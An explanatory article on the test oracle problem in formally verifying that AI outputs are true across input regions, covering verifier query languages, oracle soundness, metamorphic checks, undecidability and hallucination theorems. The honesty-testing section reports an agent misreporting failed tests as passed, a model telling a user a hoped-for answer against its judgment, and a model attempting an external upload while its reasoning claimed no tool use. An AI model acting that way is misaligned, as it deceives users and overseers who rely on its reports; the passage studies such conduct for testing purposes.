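# The test oracle problem in specifying true AI outputs over input regions

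## What it means to require true outputs for every input in a region

The test oracle problem is the difficulty of deciding whether a program's output is correct. Running a program on a test input takes little effort, and other programs can generate millions of inputs, but someone or something must still judge each output, and for many programs nobody has a quick way to do that. A test oracle is whatever judges the outputs. It may be a person with a reference book, an older version of the same program, or a formula.

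The test oracle problem is harder when the program is an AI system and the goal is a proof instead of a test. Formal verification uses mathematics to show that a program meets a specification on every input in some range, including inputs nobody has tried. For neural networks, this is usually an input-output specification, a condition on the network's inputs and outputs but not its internal workings. To require true outputs in such a specification, someone has to supply a function that separates true outputs from false ones, and any gaps or mistakes in that function carry over to the proof.

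### The formula and the search for a counterexample

Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, state the basic verification problem as an implication: if the input x belongs to a set X, then the network's output f(x) belongs to a set Y. For an image classifier, X might hold every image that differs only slightly from one photograph of a cat, and Y every output that ranks "cat" first. (This is local robustness, which takes the right label for granted.) One set Y serves for the whole of X there. Truth does not work like that, because the acceptable answer changes with the question, so the condition has to apply to input and output together. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) has the more general form: g(x, net(x)) ≥ 0 for all x in a region, where the sign of g separates desirable outputs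 from undesirable ones. With truth as the thing desired, the requirement becomes

for all x in R, T(x, f(x)) = 1.

Here f is the system, and R is the input region, a set of inputs that is often too large to list and so is described by constraints or a template. T is the truth function: T(x, y) is 1 if y is a true answer to x and 0 if it is not. T takes y as an argument because many questions have more than one true answer; "Name a prime number above 100" has infinitely many. The formula also requires f to give one output per input, so it covers a language model that picks its words partly at random only if the random draws are fixed or included in x.

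A verifier is a program that tries to prove or refute a statement of this form. To refute it, the verifier needs a counterexample, which is some x in R with T(x, f(x)) = 0. A region of real-valued inputs has infinitely many points, so verifiers work on whole sets instead of trying inputs one at a time. Some of the methods that Liu and colleagues survey push the entire region through the network layer by layer, compute a set that contains every output the network can produce, and compare this set with the acceptable outputs. Other methods turn the network into constraints in an optimisation problem, or split the region into pieces and search each piece. Many of these methods approximate, so the computed set of outputs may be larger than the real one. A verifier may then report a violation that does not exist, or return "unknown".

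Most verifiers read their problems in a common language, VNN-LIB, which the annual competition of neural network verifiers also uses. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines the current version, in which a query declares one or more networks and makes assertions about their inputs and outputs. The assertions may use comparisons, addition, subtraction, multiplication, "and" and "or", but not quantifiers such as "for all". The solver either finds an input that makes every assertion true or shows that no such input exists. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that a person who wants to check a "for all" property has to negate it by hand before encoding it. The competition's rules, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), follow the same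 convention. A specification defines what would count as a counterexample, and "unsatisfiable" means that the property is proved.

To prove that every output over R is true, the verifier needs a definition of a false output, written in comparisons and arithmetic, that applies at every point of R. The verifier's search can reach any of those points, and there is no property to prove where T is undefined.

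People have found ways to check properties that VNN-LIB cannot express directly. One benchmark in the 2026 competition concerns a network that predicts how to run an electricity grid. A prediction fails if it violates the grid's physical constraints by more than a set tolerance. Those constraints involve sines and cosines, which VNN-LIB does not support, so the benchmark's proposers added a second component to the network that calculates the violations from the predictions. The query then needs only a simple comparison. The same method would work for any T that someone can write as network layers, but it doesn't help when nobody can write T.

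A tester needs much less than a verifier. Someone who runs 300 inputs needs 300 verdicts, can choose inputs whose answers are easy to look up, and can discard any that turn out to be ambiguous. But Terragni (2026) observes in *From Untestable to Testable* that language models' answers are so sensitive to phrasing, and their failures so sparse, that real confidence may take millions of inputs, more than anyone can afford to label by hand. A tester who runs short of money can still stop and report what the sample showed, while a verifier that covers only part of R has not proved the formula.

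### Sums and mayors

The template "What is a + b?", with a and b as whole numbers from 0 to 999, gives a million questions, and T is one line of arithmetic: T(x, y) = 1 exactly when y = a + b. For a small network that takes two numbers and returns a third, the query might be: a and b lie between 0 and 999, and either y − a − b > 0.5 or a + b − y > 0.5. The VNN-LIB grammar includes every symbol in this query. If the solver finds no solution, the network's output rounds to the right sum for every pair of whole numbers in the region. The output is also within 0.5 of the sum for fractional inputs, which the template doesn't include. For a language model, T would also have to read digits out of text, which takes more code but no more knowledge.

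A million questions is few enough to run them all. If a and b can have up to twenty digits, the region grows to 10^40 questions, but T is still the same single line.

The question "Who was mayor of town t on date d?" has about 365 million instances for ten thousand towns and a century of dates, far fewer than 10^40. But no rule computes the mayor from t and d, so T would have to be a table. The table would compress well, since a mayor usually serves for years, but each entry would still depend on a historical record. Some records have burned, some elections ended in dispute, and some towns had an acting mayor or no mayor at all on the date in question. Nobody can therefore write down all of T, though a historian could settle many of the entries, and a tester with 300 questions could pay one to do so.

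A wrong entry in the table does more damage than a missing one. If the table is wrong and the system is right, the verifier reports a correct output as a counterexample. If both contain the same mistake, perhaps because both come from the same almanac, the verifier "proves" that a false output is true, without any warning.

Verifiers currently prove much simpler properties about language than the one in the mayors example. The 2026 competition includes a benchmark called safeNLP, which its proposers motivate partly by European legislation requiring chatbots to disclose, when asked, that they are not human. The networks in it have one hidden layer of 128 units and sort sentences into two classes. To build a specification, the proposers take a sentence from the positive class, generate misspellings and rewordings of it, convert these to vectors with a language model, and draw the smallest box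 around the vectors in a 30-dimensional space. The verifier must show that the network labels every point in the box "positive". The proposers set this as the correct label for the whole box before the verifier starts. A proof shows that the network recognises a kind of sentence, but the specification doesn't cover whether a chatbot then replies truthfully.

### Howden, Weyuker and the unknowable oracle

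Software testing researchers encountered this difficulty decades before language models existed. Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015), in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, trace the term "test oracle" to work William Howden published in 1978. Weyuker (1982), in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs*, describes non-testable programs as those "written in order to determine the answer in the first place". Nobody would need such a program if someone already had the correct answer. A language model is non-testable in this sense exactly to the extent that it is useful as a source of information. One early remedy was the pseudo-oracle, a second, independently written program whose output should match that of the first.

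Barr and colleagues surveyed 694 publications that appeared between 1978 and 2012. In 317 of them, the oracle comes from a formal specification. Another 245 derive it from existing material, such as documentation or a previous version of the program, and 76 rely on faults that can be recognized without a specification, such as crashes. The remaining 56 address how to test without an automatic oracle. Crash detectors take the least effort, since a program that reads past the end of its memory often stops with an error message. They have no obvious counterpart for truth, because a false sentence about a mayor has the same form as a true one.

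Their formal definitions apply here almost unchanged. A test oracle D is a partial function from what a tester did and observed to "true" or "false", so it may give no verdict on some cases. A partial oracle may also check only some of what correctness requires. They contrast D with the ground truth oracle G, which is total (it has a verdict on everything) and always right. They write that G cannot be known "in all but the most trivial cases", and they keep it as a concept to measure real oracles against. The truth function T is G for questions and answers, and the sums are one of the trivial cases in which it can be known.

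Verifiers are programs too, so the competition's organisers also face an oracle problem. As Ladner and colleagues explain, nobody generally knows in advance whether a given property holds. When two tools disagree, the one reporting a violation must supply a counterexample, and the organisers accept its answer only if the counterexample works when they run it through the network themselves. This check can't detect an error when every tool wrongly reports "proved". One benchmark therefore consists of 100 artificial problems built from logical formulas whose answers the author knew beforehand, half of them satisfiable and half not. Another contains counterexamples that its designers hid where standard search methods have trouble finding them. Inputs like these, whose correct answers people know independently of the system under test, are anchors.

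### Sound checks and complete checks

Since T is out of reach for most regions, anyone who wants a guarantee has to use some other check D instead. The value of that guarantee depends on how D relates to G. D is sound if D implies G, meaning that whatever D accepts is true. D is complete if G implies D, meaning that D accepts everything true, so whatever it rejects is false. *Programs, Tests, and Oracles* (Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl, 2011) gives equivalent definitions and calls an oracle with both properties perfect.

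A check on sums that looks only at the last digit accepts 27 as the answer to 12 + 15, but it also accepts 37. It is complete because it never rejects a correct sum, but it is not sound because it accepts some wrong ones. For the mayors, a check could accept only answers that appear on a list of terms of office confirmed by a careful historian. This check is sound, assuming the historian made no mistakes, but it is incomplete because it rejects the right answer for every town the historian didn't cover. Neither property is enough by itself, since an oracle that accepts everything is complete, as Staats and colleagues note, and one that rejects everything is sound.

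Staats and colleagues also report that most oracles in research and practice are meant to be complete, and that oracles are rarely sound, typically because they check only some of a program's outputs. Completeness can fail over minor differences. In their example, an oracle requires exactly 1⅓ and rejects 1.3334, though that value is close enough for the application. Matching free-text answers against an answer key can fail in the same way.

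Suppose a verifier proves that D(x, f(x)) = 1 for every x in R. If D is sound, every output in the region is true. If D is only complete, some outputs may still be false, and the more useful result would be a single x with D(x, f(x)) = 0, which establishes a definite error. If D is a partial oracle, the verifier also needs a value for the cases where D is undefined. Counting them as accepted can make D unsound, and counting them as rejected can make it incomplete. The sections below sort all the substitutes for T by soundness, completeness and the share of R that a check covers.

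Researchers also describe verifiers as "sound" or "complete", which can be confusing. Liu and colleagues call a verifier sound if the property holds whenever the verifier reports that it does, and complete if it never returns "unknown" and never reports a violation that doesn't exist. Both terms concern the proof rather than the check, so a sound verifier with an unsound check yields a valid proof of the wrong statement.

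A very reliable check may not be enough when the output must be true for every input. Barr and colleagues allow for probabilistic oracles, which return a number between 0 and 1 instead of a verdict. They relax soundness and completeness accordingly, so that the oracle must be right more often than a fair coin, by a margin large enough for repeated sampling to build confidence. This is often fine in testing, where a judge who errs once in a thousand verdicts barely changes an estimate of a system's error rate, unless the system errs about as rarely. Over the million sums, though, the same judge gives about a thousand wrong verdicts. A search for a violation looks for inputs where the check returns 0, so if the system is right everywhere, the search can find only the judge's mistakes. Repeated sampling helps only with errors that vary from one sample to the next, so it can't correct a judge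 who has a fixed wrong belief about some town.

Barr and colleagues mention one solution, which they call purely philosophical. It treats the human oracle as correct by definition, so that correctness becomes a matter of human assessment. This may be the right view for the tone of a letter. It does not help with the example of the mayors, because no assessment made today changes who held the office.

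### Metamorphic relations

A tester can sometimes catch errors without knowing any correct answer. For example, suppose a tester has a program p that computes sines, but no table of sines to check it against. Since sin(x) = sin(π − x) for every x, the tester can run p on 0.3 and on π − 0.3. If the results differ by more than rounding error, at least one is wrong, though the comparison doesn't show which. This equality is a metamorphic relation, which is a relation that correct outputs to two or more related inputs must satisfy. In Terragni's formulation, if the inputs stand in relation R_i, the outputs must stand in relation R_o. Here R_i is "the inputs add up to π" and R_o is "the outputs are equal". Defining the relation takes effort only once, and it then applies to as many pairs of inputs as a machine can generate.

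A metamorphic relation is complete as a check, because correct sines always pass it. It is not sound, because some wrong programs also pass, such as one that returns 0 for every input or one that returns twice the sine. The corresponding check for the mayors is to ask the question in two wordings and require the same name both times. A system that gives the same wrong name twice passes. Rewording may also slightly change the question's meaning, in which case two different answers may both be right and the check is no longer quite complete.

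Unlike T, such a relation can often be given to a verifier. Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB assumed a single network with a single input and output, so comparing two runs of a network required merging two copies of it into one file first. In version 2.0, Roy and colleagues let a query declare the same network twice and constrain the two copies jointly. For a sine network, the query would describe two inputs that sum to π and outputs that differ by more than some tolerance, without using the sine function itself.

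### Truth as a stand-in for honesty

Some of the interest in true outputs is really an interest in honest ones. *Truthful AI* (Evans et al., 2021) defines the two properties separately. Roughly, a system is truthful if it asserts only true statements, and honest if it asserts only statements it believes. Evans and colleagues accept that nobody has full knowledge of what is true. Truth is still the more practical standard to check, because an outsider can compare an assertion with a source such as a town archive, but cannot yet inspect a neural network's beliefs in the same way.

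Substituting truth for honesty can fail an honest system and pass a dishonest one. Evans gives an example on the Alignment Forum of a system that believes the Earth is flat and can say so without being dishonest. Likewise, a system whose training data contained a misprinted list of mayors may sincerely name the wrong person, and T returns 0. Now suppose the system's best judgment is that Jones held the office, but it says Smith because the user evidently hopes to hear that name. If the archive shows that it was Smith, T returns 1 even though the system lied.

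*Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) proposed replacing truth with the system's own judgment as the standard. Its formula says that an output y contains an honesty bug if the situation requires faithful communication and the output's stance on some proposition p differs from that of the judgment the system held when it made the claim. Accidentally true lies therefore count as bugs, while sincere mistakes do not. But because the formula refers to the judgment as well as to x and y, it is no longer an input-output specification, and someone has to find out what the judgment was.

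Xiao and colleagues devote a section of the paper to this second oracle problem. They imagine an agent that must run a set of software tests and report whether all of them passed. The log records a failure, but the agent reports that everything passed. A tester can tell from the log that the report is false, but not whether the agent misread the log or misreported it. If the agent's original reasoning text includes a remark that one test failed, and no later change of mind, they count this as direct evidence of an honesty bug, on the explicit assumption that the text reflects the model's judgment. That assumption can fail, and they cite a report by the AI company Cohere of a model that attempted an external upload while its reasoning text described replying without using any tools. If the reasoning text is missing, a tester can ask the system follow-up questions, though it may have changed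 its judgment by then. If the available evidence doesn't settle the question, the verdict is "inconclusive".

### Saying nothing false by saying nothing

There is an easy way to satisfy a truth specification. Let f answer every question about every mayor with "I don't know".

Whether "I don't know" counts as a true output depends on how strictly one reads T. On a strict reading, it is not a true answer to who was mayor, so T returns 0 and the system fails. The formula then requires an answer to every question in R, including those where the records burned, and no system can meet it except by lucky guesses. A specifier who wants to allow for ignorance will loosen T to reject only outputs that contain a false statement, but then a system can pass by abstaining on every input. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that a system trivially satisfies all of their own definitions if it makes no statements.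 Banning abstention would not be enough, because a system could still answer "The mayor was whoever held the office on that date," which is an on-topic assertion and true for every town that had a mayor.

The specification therefore also needs a condition, I(x, y) = 1, that the output is informative enough to be worth having. This is easier to check than T, because a program can confirm that an output contains a single number or names a particular person without determining whether the number or person is right. Evans similarly says that truthful systems are most useful if they are also knowledgeable and candid, meaning willing to answer as well as they can.

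Requiring both T and I at every point of R brings back the problem of unanswerable questions. One repair is to shrink R to the questions that have known answers, but identifying them requires much of the same knowledge that T did. Another is to allow abstention at any point but require informative answers on some minimum share of the region, say 90 percent. Unlike the original formula, this requirement concerns a proportion, so no single input can refute it. It belongs to probabilistic verification, which aims to prove bounds on how often a property holds. A 90 percent minimum also doesn't specify which questions can go unanswered, so the remaining tenth may consist of questions about small towns and disputed elections that people cannot easily look up for themselves.

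## Mathematical limits on defining and computing a truth function

The mayors have no complete T because some of the records burned. Other truth functions are missing for reasons that no archive could fix.

In some cases T is undefinable, meaning that no formula in the language at hand picks out the true answers. The classic example is arithmetic, where no arithmetical formula can define truth. T can also be definable but uncomputable. For "Does program P halt?", a formula picks out the true answers, but no program can compute them for every P. For the burned records, T is merely unknown, since one name is right but nobody can tell which. Some questions have no determinate answer. "Was the mayor tall?" is vague if the mayor was 180 centimetres tall, and "Is the mayor in office?" has no answer until someone specifies a town and a date.

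A specifier can often make an indeterminate question determinate by rewording it, for example by defining "tall" as over 185 centimetres or by adding the town and date to x. The new question has an answer, but it may not be the question the user wanted answered. Most of the theorems below assume that this rewording has been done and that every output is either true or false.

### Tarski's theorem

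Alfred Tarski proved in 1933 that no formula in the language of arithmetic can define truth for all sentences of that language. The language has symbols for zero, "the next number", addition, multiplication and "less than", plus logical words such as "not" and "for all". His proof uses a sentence that refers to itself.

1. Give every formula a number, for instance by treating its characters as digits. Formulas about numbers can then describe other formulas.
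2. Suppose that some formula True(n) holds exactly when n is the number of a true sentence.
3. Let sub(x) be the number of the sentence that results from taking formula number x and writing the numeral for x in place of its variable. This is a mechanical operation on text, and arithmetic can express it.
4. The formula "not True(sub(x))" has a number of its own, d. Write d in place of x, and call the resulting sentence L. It reads "not True(sub(d))".
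5. By the definition of sub, sub(d) is the number of L itself. So L holds exactly when True fails for L's own number.
6. If L is true, True must hold for its number, which makes L false. If L is false, True must fail for its number, which makes L true. The formula supposed in step 2 therefore cannot exist.

Steps 3 to 5 work for any formula in place of "not True", a result called the fixpoint theorem. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (Saitou and Noguchi, 2026) proves this theorem and Tarski's theorem in Lean, a program that checks proofs.

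The theorem applies when a language is used to define truth for all of its own sentences. *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (2025) notes that the theorem doesn't rule out defining truth for a restricted language, or defining it in a stronger one. For example, set theory can define arithmetical truth. Arithmetic can also define truth for limited classes of its own sentences, and Saitou and Noguchi construct partial truth formulas of this kind.

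English contains the word "true" and can refer to its own sentences, so it has the same difficulty. *Truth and meaningfulness* (2025) further concludes from Tarski's reasoning that not even every meaningful sentence can have a definite truth value. Philosophers disagree about that, but a specifier can usually avoid the dispute, for instance with the template "Who was mayor of town t on date d?", which never produces a question about truth.

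A stronger language can define T but provides no way to compute it. Evaluating "for all n" by the set-theoretic definition would require checking infinitely many numbers. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves that no algorithm sorts all arithmetic sentences into true and false. No program can even list all the true ones and nothing else, however long it runs.

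### Does program P halt?

Arithmetic can define halting. A program P halts if there is a number that encodes a run of P from its first step to a stop. But Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can decide in every case whether a program halts.

Suppose a program H always gives the right answer. A second program, D, takes the text of any program and uses H to predict whether that program would halt when given its own text. If H's answer is "yes", D loops forever. If it is "no", D stops. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of the prediction, so H's answer is wrong.

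Anyone can still confirm a true "yes" in principle by running P until it halts. Running P never confirms a "no", because a program that has not stopped yet may stop later. Other methods can prove some "no" answers, such as when a program's only instruction is to repeat forever. But no single method can confirm every "no", because running it alongside P would then decide every case, which is impossible.

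A practical check might run P for a billion steps and accept the answer "yes" only if P has stopped by then. This check is sound, but it is incomplete because it rejects the correct "yes" for a program that needs a billion and one steps.

More computing time would eliminate some wrong rejections, but infinitely many would remain. Amer and colleagues prove this for any undecidable kind of truth, as long as the system can produce every possible string. If a sound check rejected only finitely many true outputs, adding them to the check as a list of exceptions would give a procedure for deciding truth, which is impossible. For the same reason, every complete check accepts infinitely many false outputs.

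These infinitely many mistakes may still be rare in practice. For any probability distribution over outputs, some finite set of strings carries nearly all the probability. A table that gives the right verdict for each string in that set and rejects every other string is sound and rarely rejects a true output. Amer and colleagues show that such a table exists, but that no single algorithm can fill it in for every such set.

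Allowing a system to abstain does not remove the limit. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) treats the impossibility of always answering "yes" or "no" correctly as a direct consequence of the halting problem, and asks how much a system can cover if it may also abstain. A consistent formal theory of arithmetic whose axioms a program can list proves some sentences, refutes others, and leaves the rest open. Imamura shows that no program can always respond while answering "yes" to every provable sentence and "no" to every refutable one, even if it may give any response, including abstaining, to the open ones. A search through all possible proofs would eventually settle every provable or refutable sentence, but it would run forever on an open one, and no program can always determine when to stop searching. So a system that always responds and never errs must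 abstain on some sentences that a longer search would have settled.

### A ground truth built to contradict the models

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, apply a diagonal argument like Turing's to language models. They treat a model as a computable function from strings to strings, and assume a ground truth function f that gives each input string exactly one correct output. They say a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from f's on at least one input.

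The proof starts with any collection of models that a program can enumerate, such as all models that run in polynomial time. A single list h0, h1, h2, ... contains each model at every stage of training (after no examples, after one, after two, and so on). A second list s0, s1, s2, ... contains the possible inputs. In an infinite table, row i, column j holds the output of h_i on s_j.

The diagonal construction sets f(s_i) to any string other than h_i(s_i), such as the next string in the list. Each model h_i is then wrong about s_i. If f(s_i) is instead chosen to differ from the outputs of all the models from h0 to h_i, then each h_k is wrong about s_k and every later input, so it makes infinitely many errors. The list can also contain just one model, so any given computable model is wrong under some ground truth.

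The proof is valid, but f need not describe anything real. If s0 is "What is the capital of France?" and h0 outputs "Paris", then f defines the correct answer as something else. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (Shi, Xi and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which every output except the model's prediction counts as true at the chosen input, which it calls a "nemesis" query.

The theorem also sets no limit on T. Xu and colleagues' f is computable, so one program could mark every answer in f's world correctly by comparing it with f(x), and another could answer every question correctly by computing f. The second program is not on the list of models that f was constructed to differ from.

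Xu and colleagues argue that their formal world is part of the real one, so hallucination is inevitable there too. This inference seems too quick, because they have shown that no model can learn every computable function, and people who ask about mayors need only one particular function. Their list of specific hard tasks is better evidence. For example, writing out every string of length n over a two-letter alphabet takes at least 2^n steps, so a model limited to polynomial time must fail when n is large enough. Nobody designed that task around a model's answers. They also accept that the theorem does not apply to a model that gets information about f from outside its training examples, such as from a database.

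If f(s) is the only correct output, a model that abstains by answering "I don't know" normally counts as wrong. Yet Xu and colleagues also say that a model that never answers never hallucinates. However many questions a model refuses, the diagonal argument applies to any unseen question it does answer.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, reply that a model without hallucinations is easy to build. It can use a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and respond "I don't know" to everything else. This example shows that the theorem implies little about ordinary facts, but it does not refute the theorem, because f could be defined so that 11 is the wrong answer to 3 + 8. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that even unavoidable errors need not be common.

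### Learning to detect falsehoods from examples

When people can't write T down, they may hope that a program will learn it from examples. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, study when this is possible. They imagine a list of possible worlds, each represented by the set of statements true in it. One of them, K, is the real world, but a detector doesn't know which. The detector receives true statements one at a time, in an order an adversary chooses, and every true statement appears eventually. It can also check whether the language model would output any given statement. After each example, the detector guesses whether everything the model can output is true. It succeeds if its guesses are right from some point on.

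The main theorem is that a detector can succeed exactly when a learner could work out from the same examples which world is the real one. Mark Gold introduced that learning problem in 1967, and *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) describes his results as "drastically negative". Dana Angluin later showed that a learner can succeed exactly when each world has a finite "tell-tale" set of its true statements, and no proper subset of that world on the list contains the whole tell-tale.

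A simple list of possible worlds fails this condition. The statements are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the possible worlds are every non-empty finite set of numbers, plus the set of all numbers. The model outputs every number. The adversary repeats "1" until the detector returns "hallucinates". This must happen eventually, because the real world might be just {1}. The adversary then repeats "2" until the detector returns "hallucinates" again, then does the same with "3", and so on. Every number appears in the full sequence, so the real world is the set of all numbers and the model was never wrong, but the detector has returned "hallucinates" infinitely many times.

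How serious this problem is depends on the list of worlds. Suppose instead that the worlds are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. The number i is then a tell-tale for the multiples of i, because any world on this list that contains i also contains all multiples of i. Karbasi and colleagues give this list as an example where detection is impossible, but it meets their stated condition for detection to be possible.

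Labelled errors change the result. If the detector receives every possible statement in some order, each correctly labelled "true" or "false", it can succeed for any countable list of worlds. It answers "does not hallucinate" until it receives a statement that is labelled false and that the model would output, then switches to "hallucinates". The switch is final because the statement is a definite error. Until then the answer is provisional, and the detector can never confirm that it has reached the point after which its guesses are right.

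Karbasi and colleagues see this as theoretical support for training on human feedback. But a correctly labelled list of all statements gives T itself, one entry at a time. Real human feedback covers a tiny part of that list and contains labelling errors, which Karbasi and colleagues leave for future work. They also acknowledge that some real statements are not clearly accurate or inaccurate.

Producing true statements is easier than judging whether a given statement is true. Karbasi and colleagues cite a theorem by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan that, for every countable collection of infinite worlds, an algorithm can learn from true examples alone to output only new true statements from some point on. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) allows false statements to continue forever at a limited rate, and proves that collections form a strict hierarchy according to how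 much hallucination must be allowed.

### An inequality between classifying and generating

Kalai and colleagues also give a lower bound on how often a model produces errors. They take a finite set of plausible strings and divide it into valid strings V and errors E. A classifier then receives strings that are half the time valid examples from the training distribution p, and half the time random members of E. It has to tell them apart. Any language model can serve as this classifier if one counts a string as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. If err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err_iiv is the classifier's error rate (for "Is-It-Valid"), then

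err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, measures calibration. If A is the set of strings above the threshold, then δ is the difference between the probability that the model gives to A and the probability that p gives to A.

The classifier misclassifies valid strings outside A and errors inside A, so 2 · err_iiv equals 1 − p(A) plus the share of E that lies in A. Each error inside A has a model probability above 1/|E|, so the model generates such errors with a probability at least equal to that share. The model's total probability outside A is 1 minus its total for A. Valid strings account for at most |V|/|E| of this, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, and the rest is the probability of errors. Adding the two error probabilities and replacing the model's total for A with p(A), which changes the sum by at most δ, proves the inequality.

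Suppose a person's birthday never appears in a model's training sample, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, of which one is valid and 364 are errors. Each date has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all and is wrong half the time. A is empty and δ is 0. The bound is 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7 percent, which is almost exactly the model's actual error rate of 364/365.

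The inequality assumes that every string is either valid or an error and that p contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues expect even higher error rates when the training data contains errors. The bound is informative only if errors greatly outnumber valid strings and δ is small. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ should be small after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to match a large body of text, because otherwise simply rescaling the model's probabilities would improve the match. Later training can break this calibration. A model that always outputs "I don't know" about birthdays that p contains has a δ near 1, so the bound places no limit on its error rate.

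A related theorem gives a lower bound on the error rate for arbitrary facts with no pattern to learn, based on the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. If 20 percent of birthday facts appear once, a calibrated model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The full theorem subtracts several terms from this share, including (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples. This term is about 12 percentage points for a million examples and 1.5 for a hundred million, so the bound without the subtracted terms holds only for very large samples.

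*Innovation* (2026) examines an earlier version of this bound, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, and derives complementary lower bounds. Without an extra assumption about how probable the unseen facts are, the earlier version has an error term that grows with the training corpus, which makes the bound vacuous once the corpus is large enough.

These bounds concern facts unknown to the model. They assume that T exists, but not that anyone can compute it. A tester who has the birth certificates can still check every answer.

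### Truth functions that a program can compute

The impossibility theorems rule out a universal T but allow many restricted ones. Presburger arithmetic covers statements about whole numbers that use addition and order but not multiplication of variables, such as "every whole number above 7 is a sum of 3s and 5s". Addition alone is too weak to express the substitution in step 3 of Tarski's proof, and a program can decide every such statement. However, the program may need too many steps to be practical. Xu and colleagues cite a lower bound of 2^(2^(cn)) steps for statements of length n, where c is a positive constant.

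Imamura lists the theory of real closed fields, which includes both addition and multiplication of real numbers, as decidable. Its formulas cannot define the set of whole numbers, so Tarski's coding cannot be used there. Adding the sine function over the whole real line would make the coding possible, because the evenly spaced zeros of sine can be used to define a copy of the whole numbers.

Linear real arithmetic is the part of this theory without products of variables, and it is enough for the query about a + b. Many networks consist of weighted sums and units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Linear formulas joined by "and" and "or" can describe such a network exactly. Adding a linear condition for a wrong sum gives a question that an algorithm can always settle, though it may take a very long time.

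Finite regions with answers of limited length are always decidable, because a finite table can hold every verdict. Even for halting, some finite table correctly lists which programs of up to a thousand characters halt. Amer and colleagues show that for an undecidable kind of truth, no algorithm can produce the right table for every length limit, so the existence of a table doesn't mean that anyone can fill it in. Undecidability doesn't cause the gaps in the mayors' table, which would fit easily on an ordinary disk.

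## Robustness proofs, which assume the correct answer instead of checking it

Most proofs about neural networks use a single known answer instead of a complete truth function. Someone labels one input, and the verifier tries to prove that the network gives the same label to every input close to it. This property is called local robustness, and the earlier cat photograph was an example. Ladner and colleagues use another example to illustrate a problem in the 2026 competition. It consists of a network that classifies MNIST images (small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits), one image, and a number ε that limits how much the image may change.

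Let x0 be the image and y0 the label that a person gave it. The input region is a ball of radius ε around x0, which is the set of all x whose distance from x0 is at most ε. A common choice of distance is the largest change to any single pixel. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.1, every pixel may become up to 0.1 lighter or darker, all at the same time. The property is

for all x in the ball, f(x) = y0.

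The property does not include the truth function T. To conclude from it that every output in the ball is true, we also need y0 to be the correct answer at every point of the ball. The person has looked only at x0, so applying y0 to the other points assumes constancy, meaning that the correct answer stays the same throughout the ball.

When the correct answer is the same throughout the ball, the check "is the output y0?" agrees with T at every point, so it is sound and complete, and one human label covers infinitely many inputs. If the correct answer changes somewhere in the ball, the check is neither sound nor complete at that point, because it accepts y0, which is false there, and rejects the true answer. The verifier does not detect this, because the query does not include the assumption that the correct answer stays the same.

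### Digits that people relabel

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested the constancy assumption by showing people altered images. Their framework uses a labelling oracle O, which maps every image to its true class, or to a "garbage class" if people could not label it. For classification, O contains the same information as T, since T(x, y) = 1 exactly when y = O(x).

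An adversarial example is an input that someone alters to cause an error, and there are two kinds. In a sensitivity-based example, a small change alters the network's output although the true class stays the same. In an invariance-based example, a small change alters the true class but the network's output stays the same. A robustness proof for radius ε rules out every sensitivity-based example within that radius, but it doesn't protect against invariance-based ones. If the true class does change somewhere within the radius, the proof guarantees that the network is wrong there.

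A smaller radius ε would make it more likely that the correct class is constant across the ball. Each image has a distance ε* to the nearest image of a different class, and the correct class can change within the ball only if ε is at least ε*. But finding ε* requires the oracle O. A small ball also leaves out many images of the same class. Shifting a handwritten 8 a few pixels to the left changes many pixels from black to white, so the shifted image can fall outside the ball even though it is still an 8.

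A better measure of distance might place every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Tramèr and colleagues call such a distance aligned with the oracle, and their Lemma 4 shows that building one is as hard as solving the classification task itself. Given an aligned distance, one could keep a single labelled example of each digit and correctly classify any new image by finding the closest of the ten. Conversely, given a perfect classifier, one could create an aligned distance by setting the distance between two images to 0 if they have the same class and 1 if they don't.

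The lemma concerns a distance that works for all images at once. A verifier only needs the class to be constant in the particular balls it examines, and people can often see that it is when ε is small enough. So the lemma rules out an easy general method for drawing regions, but it doesn't show that any given region is wrong.

For each of 100 MNIST test images, a program searched for an image of a different digit that resembled it after small rotations, shifts and changes of size. It then moved the original's pixels towards that image as far as ε allowed. One member of the team altered 50 images by hand in a pixel editor. Forty people labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits, and a label counted as changed if at least 70 percent of them agreed on a new one. At ε = 0.3, the label changed for 21 percent of the automatically altered images and 26 percent of the hand-altered ones. At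 ε = 0.4, the rates were 37 percent and 88 percent. The label never changed for an unaltered image.

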